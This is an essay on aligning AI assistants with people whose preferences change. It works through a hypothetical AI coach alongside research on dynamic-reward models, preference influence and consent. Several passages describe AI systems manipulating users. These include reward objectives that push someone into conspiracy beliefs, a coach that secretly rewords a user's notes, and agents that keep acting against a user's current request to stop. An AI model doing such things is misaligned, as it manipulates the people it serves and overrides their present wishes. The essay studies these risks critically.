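*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. In a harder version of the case, developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It would then ignore her original request and support her fast-food habit. Alice would end up sincerely content, though the Alice who made the original request might have been horrified.

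Nadia's coach faces the same problem in March, the third month, when she writes, "I want to stop. My work matters more to me than I realized." In January she told the coach to ignore such messages, and if the coaching continues, by July she may be glad it ignored this one. A friend could use judgement, but a company that builds coaches has to decide in advance whether the coach should follow what she wanted in January, what she wants now, or what she may want by July.

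### A model of someone who changes

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the situation changes, and the system receives a numerical reward. It looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward. The function that assigns rewards stays the same throughout, so the model can't represent a person whose preferences change.

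Carroll and colleagues extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- S, the situations the world can be in, such as Nadia being at the office at six
- Θ, the states of mind the person can be in, each written θ
- A, the actions open to the AI, such as sending a reminder or doing nothing
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a turns situation s and state of mind θ into s′ and θ′
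- R(θ; s, a, s′), the rating that a person in state of mind θ would give to that step

A state of mind includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because the usual methods of using people's feedback to learn what they want can't tell the three apart. The model also lets a person in one state of mind rate what happens to her in another. In January, for example, Nadia has an opinion about what the coach should do in March, even though she expects to have changed by then.

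If one policy scores best by the ratings of every self the person could become, the AI can follow it without choosing between selves. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous. Nadia's case is ambiguous because her January ratings favour continuing and her March ratings favour stopping.

### Two ways of keeping score

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system later does nothing, he returns to his old views. He rates the two actions very differently depending on which views he holds:

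| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob with his original views | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

One natural way to score the system is to let Bob rate each step according to the views he has at that step. This is the real-time-reward objective:

R(θ₀; s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(θ₁; s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(θ₂; s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The first time the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory, he still has his original views, so the system scores −100. After that he is a conspiracy theorist, and each further theory scores +100. Over two steps, showing him theories scores −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing scores 10 + 10 = 20. Over three steps, showing him theories scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30. Over ten steps, the totals are 800 and 100. So a system that plans three or more steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he strongly objects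 at the start.

Maximizing this objective can mean making a change that every version of the person opposes. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, someone rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, they rate being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. Both selves would rather be left alone, but the influenced self gives higher ratings to everything. Over three steps, influencing the person twice and then stopping gives a total rating of 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for leaving them alone throughout. A coach could likewise raise its score by making Nadia easier to please, without giving her anything she wants.

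The initial-reward objective avoids this by letting the starting self rate every step:

R(θ₀; s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(θ₀; s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(θ₀; s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

If Bob starts with his original views, three steps of conspiracy theories now score −300 and doing nothing scores +30, so the system leaves him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted, the theories score +300 and doing nothing scores −300. The system would then keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he regained his old views, it would lead him back to them. Asking him again periodically might not help, because by then he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

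Under this objective, the coach would keep trying to make Nadia less ambitious because she wanted that in January, whatever she learned in the meantime. It could also make her unhappy without lowering its score. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that scores every step by his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though by then he rates each step at −10.

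Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once the nudge has energized her, she rates nudges at +100 and wishes the trainer would always give them. Many people who would follow Bob's original views and protect him from the conspiracy theories would let the trainer override Diana's, at least sometimes. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule that uses only the ratings can treat them differently.

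The difference between them must therefore lie in something the numbers leave out, such as how the change came about or whether the person had asked for it, as Nadia did. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent a wish to be influenced only indirectly, through high ratings for the influencing actions. They suggest letting people rate the move from one state of mind to another, which would represent Nadia's second-order preference directly. That wouldn't settle the case, though, because she may rate that move differently in March too.

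### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. The last column of this table applies each of them to Nadia's message.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main fault | Nadia asks to stop in March |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The self who exists at each step | Often rewards making people easier to satisfy | Continue, if happier months later outweigh a bad one now |
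| Final reward | The self at the end, for every step | Ignores all earlier objections | Continue, if she will approve in July |
| Initial reward | The self at the start, for every step | Can lock in early wishes or make later selves miserable | Continue |
| Natural-shifts reward | The selves who would have existed without the AI | Gives up on improving on the natural course, and can still reward harmful influence | Depends on what she would want by now without a coach |
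| Constrained real-time reward | The self who exists at each step, but preferences must develop as they would have without the AI | Often permits little except doing nothing | Stop trying to change her, and never start |
| Myopic reward | The present self, for one step only | Makes the AI less capable, and can still reward clickbait or flattery | Stop |
| Privileged reward | One self that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and the AI may still push the person away from that self | Depends on who picked |
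| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often leaves doing nothing as the only choice | Stop, and probably never start |

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, accepts a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be made better for one self without becoming worse for another. This works well for Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. It works badly for Nadia. One of the people she could become would object to the coaching, so ParetoUD would have ruled it out in January, when she was asking for it.

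The choice matters even if a company never makes it deliberately. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of finished replies. Carroll and colleagues think this training resembles the final-reward objective if each fragment of text counts as a step, or the myopic one if each reply does. A coach trained this way might continue or stop in March for reasons unrelated to what Nadia told it in January.

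These comparisons assume that the AI knows how every possible self would rate everything, which no real coach does. Carroll and colleagues reasonably take this to strengthen their conclusion, since the disagreement would remain even with perfect information. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends who change their minds, even without a theory of which self's wishes count.

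### Giving each self a share

Most of these objectives let a single self decide at any given step. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) instead gives several selves a say. It imagines someone who has close friends, spends much of their free time helping to run an evening club for disabled adults, and is deciding whether to adopt a child. This person would now rather keep their present life, but they know that as a parent they would come to prefer parenthood. Pettigrew, who struggled with the same decision, argues that he should see himself as a collective of selves with different values. Whichever self is deciding should use a weighted average of how past, present and future selves would value each option.

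Suppose Nadia's selves score the two options out of 10. Each option leads to a different Nadia, so each July score comes from a different self.

| | Continue coaching | Stop coaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nadia in January | 8 | 3 |
| Nadia in March | 2 | 7 |
| Nadia in July, after that choice | 9 | 7 |

If all three selves get equal weight, continuing averages 6.3 and stopping 5.7, so the coach continues. If the March self gets a weight of 0.5, the July self 0.3 and the January self 0.2, continuing scores 5.3 and stopping 6.2, so the coach stops. Pettigrew leaves open how to set the weights. He asks whether the present self should get more weight than the others and whether past selves must get any.

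Coaching also raises a difficulty of its own. If only January and March count, and count equally, both options score 5. July's 9 breaks the tie, but the woman will become the person who gives that score only if the coach continues its work. An expectant adopter can reasonably give weight to the parent they would become, because the child isn't trying to raise the score that parent would give. A coach may be trying to raise the woman's July score, so its maker shouldn't give much weight to the coach's forecast that she will be grateful.

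Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's approach is a significant step forward but raise two problems. Someone who resets the weights at each decision can end up with an inconsistent plan, such as stopping in March and resuming in April. And a person's present scores may already reflect how much she cares about her future selves, in which case averaging counts that concern twice.

Pettigrew also considers letting second-order preferences decide, but these often change together with first-order ones. In January, Nadia wanted to be someone who cared less about rank. If by March she both wants the partnership and is glad that she wants it, her second-order preferences have changed too, and the coach still has to choose between January's and March's. He is also not satisfied with resolute choice, the view that one should adopt the plan that looks best now and follow it to the letter. That would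 make it irrational ever to form new preferences and act on them, and he doesn't see why "the dead hand of the past" should have so tight a grip.

Approval afterwards is no better as a test. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get someone to adopt a child. She comes to love the child and says she is glad when she learns what the government did. As Pettigrew points out elsewhere, such a person approves only because the influence changed her values. Carroll and colleagues report that Pettigrew proposed asking people both before and after, and accepting the influence only if they approve both times. This rules out the government's scheme. But Nadia approved in January and may approve again in July, so her coaching could pass this test even though she asked it to stop in March. ParetoUD would count her March objection, but it would also rule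 out nearly everything else.

### Has she changed, or is she giving in?

All these methods take Nadia's message as a true report of what she wants in March. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, asks how an adviser should decide whether to believe such a message. The adviser can "drop anchor" by keeping to the values the user began with, which may miss a real change, or "chase the horizon" by following the user's latest statements, which may indulge every lapse. Lang calls this choice the Anchoring Problem.

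The adviser he has in mind builds two models of its user from interviews, questionnaires and perhaps data from their devices. The digital duplicate represents the person as they are, and the aspirational self represents the person they want to become. The adviser chooses each piece of advice to narrow the gap between the two. Nadia's duplicate would show her staying late and checking her email at dinner, while her aspirational self would show her at home, not minding that she missed the meeting.

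Lang's example is a lapsed vegetarian who asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The adviser reminds the user of their wish to be a vegetarian, and the user replies that this isn't who they are. If nobody has misunderstood anybody, Lang sees three possible explanations, which apply to Nadia as follows:

- **A poor model.** Nadia complained in January about being tired, and the coach wrongly concluded that she wanted to be less ambitious.
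- **A real change.** The coach understood her correctly, but she has since come to value her work more.
- **Weakness of will or self-ignorance.** She still holds the values she described in January, but living by them has become hard, and she is now denying them.

An honest and self-aware user can often show whether the model was wrong about her or she has changed. If Nadia says she never wanted to care less about rank, the model was probably wrong. If she says she no longer wants to, she has probably changed. But someone giving in to temptation may say either and believe it.

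Lang explains such lapses using the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of weakness of will, in which people can hold two conflicting outlooks but can't fully occupy both at once, much as one can see a drawing as a duck or as a rabbit but not as both. They endorse the dominant outlook when they deliberate, but the subordinate one still moves them. Lang suggests that an adviser should support the dominant outlook by default. That outlook should remain open to challenge, though, because a new value may begin as a subordinate one. For example, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong, and an adviser that held him to his considered principles would have had him turn Jim in.

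Lang's remedy is "co-reasoning," a continuing conversation in which both sides give reasons. The adviser can point to patterns in what the user has said and done, and the user can explain what it felt like and what has happened since. Nadia's coach might ask what she was thinking when she wrote, whether the plan had seemed too hard before, and what is different this time. It would expect a fuller explanation for a sudden, major change than for a small one with an obvious cause. She would only have to prove that she has come to care more about her work, not that it is worth caring about. The coach couldn't force her to do anything, but it could decline to revise its picture of her until she gave it a reason.

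This seems a good way to find a poor model, since Nadia can correct a mistaken summary of what she said. It is much less clear whether conversation can distinguish a real change of mind from weakness of will. Suppose two women send the coach the same message Nadia did. One has spent a month reconsidering her life, and the other lost a client that afternoon and can't bear to fall behind. When the coach asks what has changed, both say they have realized how much they enjoy the work.

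Lang proposes looking at how the person feels about the change. A sense of having betrayed oneself suggests weakness, while a feeling of distance from the old aspiration suggests a real change. But a woman who has sincerely chosen her career may still feel guilty about her children, and someone good at making excuses may feel no conflict at all. Lang treats these feelings as evidence that other facts can outweigh. He admits that in the hardest cases, telling the two apart by dialogue "seems almost hopeless". His proposal is philosophical, and he offers no data on how often an adviser using it would judge correctly.

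Asking for reasons also favours people who are good at giving them. Nadia argues for a living and could make a convincing case for a decision she would regret the next morning, while a less articulate user might be unable to explain a real change of mind. The coach also would not have asked Nadia to explain herself if she had written in March to say that everything was going well. A coach that questions objections but not agreement will keep some people in coaching who ought to leave.

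Callard's account raises a deeper problem. Lang accepts that deliberation can't settle a conflict between two such outlooks, so the person has to decide. If so, there may be no fact in March about which Nadia is the real one, and the coach's questions would help create the answer they were meant to reveal.

The coach could learn more by waiting than by asking further questions. If Nadia repeats her request on several calm mornings, a bad afternoon no longer explains it. But the coaching has to pause in the meantime, or her answer in April will partly reflect another month of it. Lang says an adviser should hold off updating its models when the evidence is unclear. This advice is ambiguous for Nadia's coach. If the coach keeps acting on its January model, it denies her request by default. It could instead leave the model unchanged and stop coaching, which doesn't require deciding whether she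 has changed.

Lang does rule out the clause Nadia wrote. He argues that people can't coherently use personalization to subject themselves to a "dictatorial" assistant that disregards their own perspective and experience. The kind of adviser he describes would have to answer her message, even though she told it in January not to.

### Logging the conflict

*Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, a working paper by Schrage from the MIT Sloan School of Management, builds on Schelling's idea that a person's successive selves compete with each other. An AI agent that only does as it is told favors whichever self is typing. Schrage proposes an "agent charter," standing instructions that tell the agent what to do, what to question and when to ask permission. Under one sample charter, written for a chief financial officer, the agent "may not treat my latest instruction as automatically superior" to earlier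 commitments.

The officer has told the agent to flag any contract renewal that raises a supplier's price by more than 5%. At eleven at night, the officer tells it to push one through anyway. The agent records that the renewal exceeds the limit and that the officer has asked to override it, then shows the officer the conflict without complying or refusing. For important decisions, the agent also asks, under the charter, what has changed since the officer made the rule: an assumption, the measure of success, a constraint or a trade-off. If nothing has changed, the agent says so. The officer can still reverse earlier decisions, and the agent records how the reversals turn out.

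Under such a charter, Nadia's coach would show her what she wrote in January next to her message from March and ask what changed. She might answer that her husband has lost his job, which changes an assumption, or that she now gives more weight to her work, which changes a trade-off. This treats her much better than silence would, and it is easier to carry out than Lang's proposal because the coach doesn't have to diagnose her.

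Schrage presents the charter as a concept, without data, so his paper doesn't show that people make better decisions when an agent confronts them with their earlier rules. Some might just learn to type a plausible reason. He also predicts that over the next decade, people who use such records will develop differently from people who let agents decide by default, but this is untested.

Neither complying nor refusing also leaves open what happens while the agent waits. A contract renewal doesn't go through in the meantime, so the agent has refused it for now. If the person asked to stop coaching, the coaching could continue. A charter therefore has to say what happens until the conflict is settled and when to settle it, since a question the agent asks at eleven at night will reach the same tired self who asked for the override.

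Schrage argues that an earlier rule's authority depends on the conditions in which the person made it: careful reflection, an explicit commitment, distance from temptation, and a willingness to let later results count for or against it. Being earlier isn't enough. If Nadia set up the coach in a hurry on the night of a missed school concert, and wrote to it in March after weeks of thought, the coach has more reason to follow her message. Schrage also warns against an agent that serves a "frozen self," because it would stop people from becoming anyone they hadn't already committed to being.

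### Limits on how a person may change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take a different approach to Carroll and colleagues' model. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and they regard some influence on people's preferences as natural and unavoidable. So they would let an AI system try to improve someone's well-being, but only in ways that respect five constraints.

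The constraint they call inner coherence limits conflict between the layers of what a person wants, from passing urges to lasting values. In their example, which is close to Nadia's life, someone works to support a family, but the demands of the job undermine their commitment to the family, so the goal may need revising. If Nadia wants the partnership mainly for her children's sake, inner coherence favours continuing. If she values the work for itself, the coach could reduce the conflict just as well by helping her care less about the evenings.

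Reflective endorsement requires that, at the end of the period, the person doesn't reject the path she took. The verdict depends on when the period ends, so the coaching fails if the coach's maker sets the date in March but may pass if the date is in July. A coach could also satisfy this constraint, like the final-reward objective, by changing what Nadia approves of.

Bounded influence is meant to prevent that. At each step t, it measures the gap Δₜ between the preferences the person is expected to have with the system and those expected under some baseline, such as having no coach. It then sets two limits:

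Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + … ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step.

Suppose the importance Nadia places on rank would be 8 out of 10 without a coach, and coaching lowers it to 7 in January, 6 in February and 5 in March. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. If the total budget B is 10 and she stays at 5, the sum reaches 9 in April and 12 in May, which is over the limit. The formula keeps adding to the total after the change has already happened, although she asked for a lasting change. Kanwal and Tran describe the second limit as a cap on speed, but as written it caps the distance from the baseline. With δ set at 2, the March gap of 3 would break the rule however gradually she reached it.

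A different formula could fix this, and Kanwal and Tran present theirs as a sketch, leaving open the baseline, the size of both limits and how to measure a gap between preferences. The baseline matters a great deal because a fall from 8 to 5 is a large effect compared with having no coach, but might be normal compared with six months of good human coaching.

Epistemic integrity means the system shouldn't increase factual errors that shape what the person wants. The coach may answer Nadia's message with an honest reminder of what she said in January, but it may not invent a statistic about how many partners get divorced.

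The remaining constraint, empowerment under uncertainty, is the clearest guide to what the coach should do in March. The less sure a system is of what a person wants, the more it should keep that person's options open. The coach can't tell whether Nadia has changed or is giving in. If it wrongly stops, she loses some progress and can start again in April. Wrongly continuing would be harder to undo, because the coach would spend the next months changing the person who would have to notice the mistake.

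Nadia's agreement could have the coach stop trying to change what she wants as soon as she asks, but keep her work email locked until the next morning, since the lock does little to change what she wants. If the coach stopped both kinds of help at once, every bad evening would interrupt the plan, which is what she wanted to prevent.

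## Does an earlier self's permission make the new values one's own?

Suppose Nadia completes the coaching. In July she would rather be at home than at the firm's dinner for new partners, and she says she is glad to feel this way. A sceptical friend points out that six months of coaching by software changed her preference, and Nadia replies that she asked for that change.

Her reply relies on the principle that a value is a person's own if her earlier self authorized the process that gave it to her. This can be called the authorization claim.

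The claim is that permission is enough to make the new values one's own. It is false if someone can authorize a process and end up with values that aren't hers. People who dislike uninvited influence often seem to assume that permission is also necessary, meaning that a person can't own a value if she never permitted the process that produced it. That second claim needs its own test.

### Permission as evidence and permission as consent

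Nadia's message in January could matter because it is evidence of what she wanted. If so, a private diary entry with the same content would be equally good evidence, and perhaps better, since she would have had nobody to impress.

Permission can also change what other people may do. A surgeon who has read in a patient's diary that she sincerely wants an operation is still not allowed to operate until she agrees to it.

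Chwang (2009) points out in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* that a person can consent to something without wanting it, or the reverse. You can agree to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant while wanting to eat at your own. You can also be glad of something you never agreed to. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and you then learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You are glad he did it, but you can still ask him to pay for the bag. Chwang connects consent with an attitude of not minding, by which a person gives up the right to complain or claim compensation.

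If that is what consent does, Nadia's consent settles whether the company that runs the coach wronged her. But whether a value is hers concerns her relation to the value, and it isn't obvious why giving up a complaint against the company should settle that too. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch separates two concerns that are both called autonomy. Sovereignty is about who has the final say over a person's life, and nonalienation is about whether her life fits her deepest commitments. Nadia's permission bears directly on sovereignty, but the authorization claim is true only if her permission also guarantees nonalienation.

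### The best case for the claim

One argument starts from Frankfurt's concern that people should themselves bring about the match between what moves them and what they want to be moved by. People rarely do this unaided. They join choirs, see therapists and move away from old friends. Nadia's coach is another such aid, and she uses it by giving it permission. If she has herself brought her wants into line with her second-order preference, it would be odd to call the new wants foreign to her.

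Another argument appeals to people's responsibility for their own characters. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) retells the philosopher Alfred Mele's stories of two killers. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was young but had reservations about it. He deliberately got rid of those reservations and has now killed a man. Sally went to bed as one of the kindest people on Earth. Overnight, a team of psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, finds that this fits everything she now values, and does it.

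At the time of the killings, Chuck and Sally have similar values and reason equally well. Yet many people hold Chuck responsible and not Sally, and an obvious difference is that Chuck worked to become what he is. Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents* quotes Mele's fuller version of the story, in which Sally had made her own character too. As a teenager, she saw that she was petty and somewhat cruel, and she worked hard to improve. Nadia is using software to do what the teenage Sally did.

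This argument applies to Chuck too, so it has the merit of not depending on whether we like the resulting values. But it doesn't fully support the authorization claim, because Chuck and the teenage Sally changed themselves by their own efforts. Their stories don't show what permission achieves when somebody else does much of the work.

People can also be responsible for things that don't express their values. Cyr mentions Mele's case of Van, who gets so drunk that he doesn't realize he is impaired, drives, and kills a pedestrian. Van is responsible for the death because he was responsible for getting drunk, but his carelessness at the wheel doesn't show what he cares about. Likewise, if the coaching leaves Nadia curt with ambitious colleagues, blaming the coach is a poor excuse. She can be responsible for the results of a process she started, whether or not those results are her own values.

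### Five versions of Nadia

Changing one detail of Nadia's story at a time helps to show how much her permission contributes.

| Version | What she permitted in January | What the coach did | Her attitude in July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open methods | Making her care less about rank, by argument and practice | Exactly that | Approves |
| Hidden methods | The same | Secretly reworded her notes so that promotion sounded like a loss | Approves, without knowing |
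| Blank cheque | "Make me better" | Decided that she should be less ambitious | Approves |
| Regret | Making her care less about rank, by argument and practice | Exactly that | Rejects her new values |
| No permission | Help with sleeping | Made her less ambitious along the way | Approves, knowing how it happened |

When the methods are open, the authorization claim correctly counts Nadia's new values as her own, but almost any other theory would too, because she also understood the methods, did the practising and agrees with the result. We can test what her permission adds by removing it and keeping the rest. If the phone-free dinners had begun because the router broke, and she had then noticed what she had been missing, her new values would seem no less her own.

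When the coach used hidden methods, she had agreed to the goal but not to how the coach reached it. The company exceeded its permission and wronged her. Her new distaste for promotion also fails Colburn's test for covert influence. Permission for a goal is therefore not enough to make the new values one's own.

A defender of the claim could require Nadia to permit the method too. Suppose she had written, "Trick me if you have to." The philosopher Brie Gertler describes a thinker who struggles to bring a belief into line with her reasons and succeeds only by using non-rational methods. Gertler argues that the thinker is responsible for the resulting belief and that the struggle expresses her rational agency. By analogy, if the coach tricked Nadia, she would still be carrying out her own reasoning from January.

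The analogy is only partial, because Gertler's thinker ends up with a belief that her own reasons support, while Nadia's low opinion of her colleagues rests on doctored notes. She would presumably drop it if she compared the notes with the originals. Her decision to let the coach trick her was her own, and the company may not have wronged her, but the opinion isn't hers in the same way.

Open-ended permission fails to make the new values Nadia's own for a different reason. "Make me better" would also have permitted a coach to make her more ambitious, if it thought she was wasting her talent. Two coaches could give her opposite values from the same three words. If permission were enough, either set would be her own, although she had asked for neither. Her message shows that she was dissatisfied and trusted the coach, and it may make her partly responsible for the risk she took. But it doesn't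 mention rank or her children, so it can't connect her with any particular view of them.

The regret version is the clearest case of permission without ownership. Everything went as agreed, and Nadia has no complaint against the company. She now finds talk of promotions dull, but she remembers caring about them, thinks of that earlier self as her real self, and wants to be that person again. If we insist that the new values are hers because she asked for them in January, we trust an old message about her over everything she can now say about herself.

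Chwang discusses two rules for deciding whether earlier consent prevails when people change their minds. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg favoured whichever decision was most voluntary. Gerald Dworkin suggested that earlier consent prevails if the person explicitly ruled out later refusal, as Nadia did. Chwang doubts that either rule always works. He imagines a creature that spends its life in a dim state, enjoying its red hat, except for five lucid minutes in which it decides the hat is demeaning and orders that nobody ever let it wear the hat again. It is far from clear that anyone should obey that order. Even if Dworkin's rule is right, it governs only what others may do to Nadia and can't make her care about something she rejects.

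In the last version, Nadia signs up only for help with her sleep. The coach moves her bedtime, which gets her home earlier, and after some months she prefers being there. She works out how this happened, thinks about it for several weeks with the app deleted, and is content with the change. Her new values seem to be her own, so an earlier self's permission is unnecessary.

Childhood also supports the view that a value can be one's own without an earlier self's permission, since nobody authorizes their upbringing. If permission from an earlier self with values of her own were required, that self's values would have needed permission too. The chain would go back to an infant who couldn't authorize anything, so nobody would own any values.

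The company might still owe this Nadia an apology if it changed her ambitions deliberately, just as the prankster owes one for the bag. Chwang would let her waive the complaint afterwards, because he thinks later consent can have the same moral effect as earlier consent. Either way, whether the company wronged her is a separate question from whether the values are hers.

### Giving permission for values one doesn't yet grasp

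Nadia's request in January can be careful and specific, but she has never been the woman she wants to become. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that this is a serious obstacle to rational choice.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such experiences teach people what something is like, which they couldn't have learned otherwise, and at the same time change their core preferences and goals. Falling in love for the first time is one example, and L. A. Paul's best-known example is becoming a parent.

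The usual way to make a rational choice is to rate each possible outcome, weight the rating by its probability and add up the results. Suppose that all Nadia needs to worry about is whether the firm will keep her on if she stops competing, and that the probability of this is p. Then the expected value of coaching is

p × u(changed, keeps job) + (1 − p) × u(changed, loses job),

where u is her rating of each outcome. She can estimate p from what happened to former colleagues. Say it is 0.8. But both ratings depend on what it would be like to live as someone who doesn't care about rank. If losing the job rates 2 and keeping it could rate anything from 3 to 9, the expected value of coaching lies somewhere between 2.8 and 7.6. If staying as she is rates 5, the calculation doesn't tell her what to do.

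Paul does not think statistics about other people can replace imagining an outcome from the inside. As Strohmaier and Messerli explain, she holds that an authentic choice requires this kind of imagining, which people cannot do before a transformative experience. She proposes that they choose instead on the basis of what she calls revelatory value. Someone who has never tasted durian can decide whether she wants to find out what it tastes like. Prospective parents can likewise ask whether they want to discover what parenthood is like and who they would become.

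Strohmaier and Messerli find a tension in this solution, because deciding whether to make a discovery doesn't involve imagining the outcome, so the decision isn't authentic by Paul's own standard. The solution also suits Nadia badly, since she hired the coach because she wanted evenings with her children. If she let it turn her into someone new because she would like to find out who that is, she would come close to permitting any change at all.

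Other philosophers think the gap is narrower. Tom Dougherty and colleagues distinguish what an experience feels like from how good it is, and argue that people can learn how good it is from testimony or similar experiences. Nadia could ask a friend who gave up on partnership five years ago. Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson object that only a "texture fetishist" would rate an outcome almost entirely by how it feels. If Nadia wants her children to have more of her time, she doesn't need to know how giving it to them will feel.

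Mathony and Messerli found that people mispredicted their own happiness about as often for ordinary experiences as for transformative ones. This weakens the case for treating transformative choices as special, but it also gives little reason to trust people's forecasts about ordinary ones.

McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, largely accept Paul's argument and add to the difficulty. People often have no settled preference until someone asks them for one. In an experiment they describe, researchers first asked some students whether they would pay $10 to attend a professor's poetry reading, and others whether they would attend if paid $10. The students asked about paying saw the reading as a better experience. So Nadia may have no fixed preference in January for her permission to reflect. McCoy and Ullman also note that people predicting their own behaviour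 give too much weight to their character and too little to their surroundings. When Nadia pictures herself in July, she may imagine being calmer and forget that she will still share an office with her rival.

Doctors face a version of this problem when they ask for informed consent. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023), in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, argue that the usual principle can't deal with transformative decisions. *Identity change and informed consent* criticizes the standard practice of presenting a possible change in identity to patients as an ordinary side effect. However, a BMJ blog post replying to an argument about abortion points out that the law already lets people consent to organ donation and high-risk surgery, and refuse treatment at the end of life, despite deep uncertainty about what will follow.

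The legal reply is convincing when permission is treated as consent. Nadia can accept a risk she doesn't fully understand, provided nobody misleads her about it, and the company can then rely on her agreement. But the reply is less convincing when her permission is treated as evidence that the new values suit her, because the less she understands them, the weaker that evidence is.

### Growing into a value

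Agnes Callard, whose account of weakness of will Lang used, argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people usually acquire new values by working toward them, rather than in a single leap into the unknown. She thinks their understanding improves as they go.

Callard gives the example of a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love music. A student who only wanted a good grade would have an ordinary reason to listen to a symphony. This student can't yet say what is so good about the symphony, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through it. But she listens in the hope of coming to hear what other people hear, and she regards her present reason as a poor version of the one she expects to have later. Callard calls this a proleptic reason, meaning one that anticipates a better reason the person can't yet fully grasp.

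Proleptic reasons allow a person to give permission without full understanding. Nadia already enjoys some evenings with her children and suspects there is more to these evenings than she has noticed, so she can ask for help finding out. If she gradually learns to appreciate the evenings, the value seems to be hers because she did the learning, which began with her request in January.

Callard's account also limits the authority of that request. An aspirant looks up to the person she is trying to become and expects that person to understand the value better than she does. Nadia's January message is therefore a first attempt to describe something she will know more about in May. If she told the coach to ignore her for six months, it couldn't learn from her as her understanding improves.

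However, the account fits only half of her plan. Learning to appreciate time with her children is a clear case of aspiration, but in losing interest in rank she may just stop caring about something, without coming to understand any value better.

A more general worry is that a cult recruit can also dimly sense some great good, distrust her present understanding and look up to those who claim to see that good clearly. The music student may be learning about something really valuable while the recruit isn't, but neither can check this at the start. A more usable difference is that the student can find out she was wrong. After a year of symphonies, she can conclude that they bore her, and her teacher has no reason to treat this as a failure of character. A coach that treated every doubt as a lapse into the old Nadia would be more like the cult than the music class.

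### When the process produces the approval

Asking Nadia in July whether she is happy with the result is a useful way to avoid these difficulties only if her answer would probably have been different had the coaching gone badly.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the coaching gave her values that suit her. If people in her position approve 90% of the time when the change suits them and 30% of the time when it doesn't, her approval raises the probability to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. Suppose instead that the coach is also good at making people approve, so they approve 95% of the time when the change suits them and 90% of the time when it doesn't. Her approval then raises the probability only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.9), or about 51%, though she might be just as sincere.

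The coach can have this effect without doing anything sinister, because choosing something can make people like it more. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes how people who choose between options that seemed equally good rationalize the decision and come to prefer the option they took. Nadia has given up six months to the plan, so she has a motive to think it was worth it.

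Chwang considers the extreme case, brainwashing, at length. He thinks that when someone objected to a change before being brainwashed and approves of it afterwards, the earlier opinion plainly counts for more. That doesn't help with children raised in a cult, who never had an earlier opinion. Nor can we dismiss every approval that an upbringing produces, since good parents also teach the values by which their children later judge them. Chwang concludes that whether an approval counts depends on how it came about. Brainwashing is illegitimate because it bypasses the person's own reasoning. By contrast, if you hold a pedestrian back from an unsafe bridge, he can still use his own judgement to decide later whether to accept what you did.

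Chwang leaves open which causes are acceptable, and points out that the same problem affects permission given in advance. If someone brainwashes you into agreeing to an operation, your agreement doesn't count, even though you gave it beforehand. So neither the permission in January nor the approval in July is enough to show that Nadia's values are her own.

### Looking at how the value arose

John Christman and Mele both take a person's history into account. On an early version of Christman's view, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. This holds only if nothing inhibited her reflection, she was minimally rational and she wasn't deceiving herself. On this version, the message Nadia sent in March asking to stop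 would count against her new values being her own, because it is a clear case of resistance.

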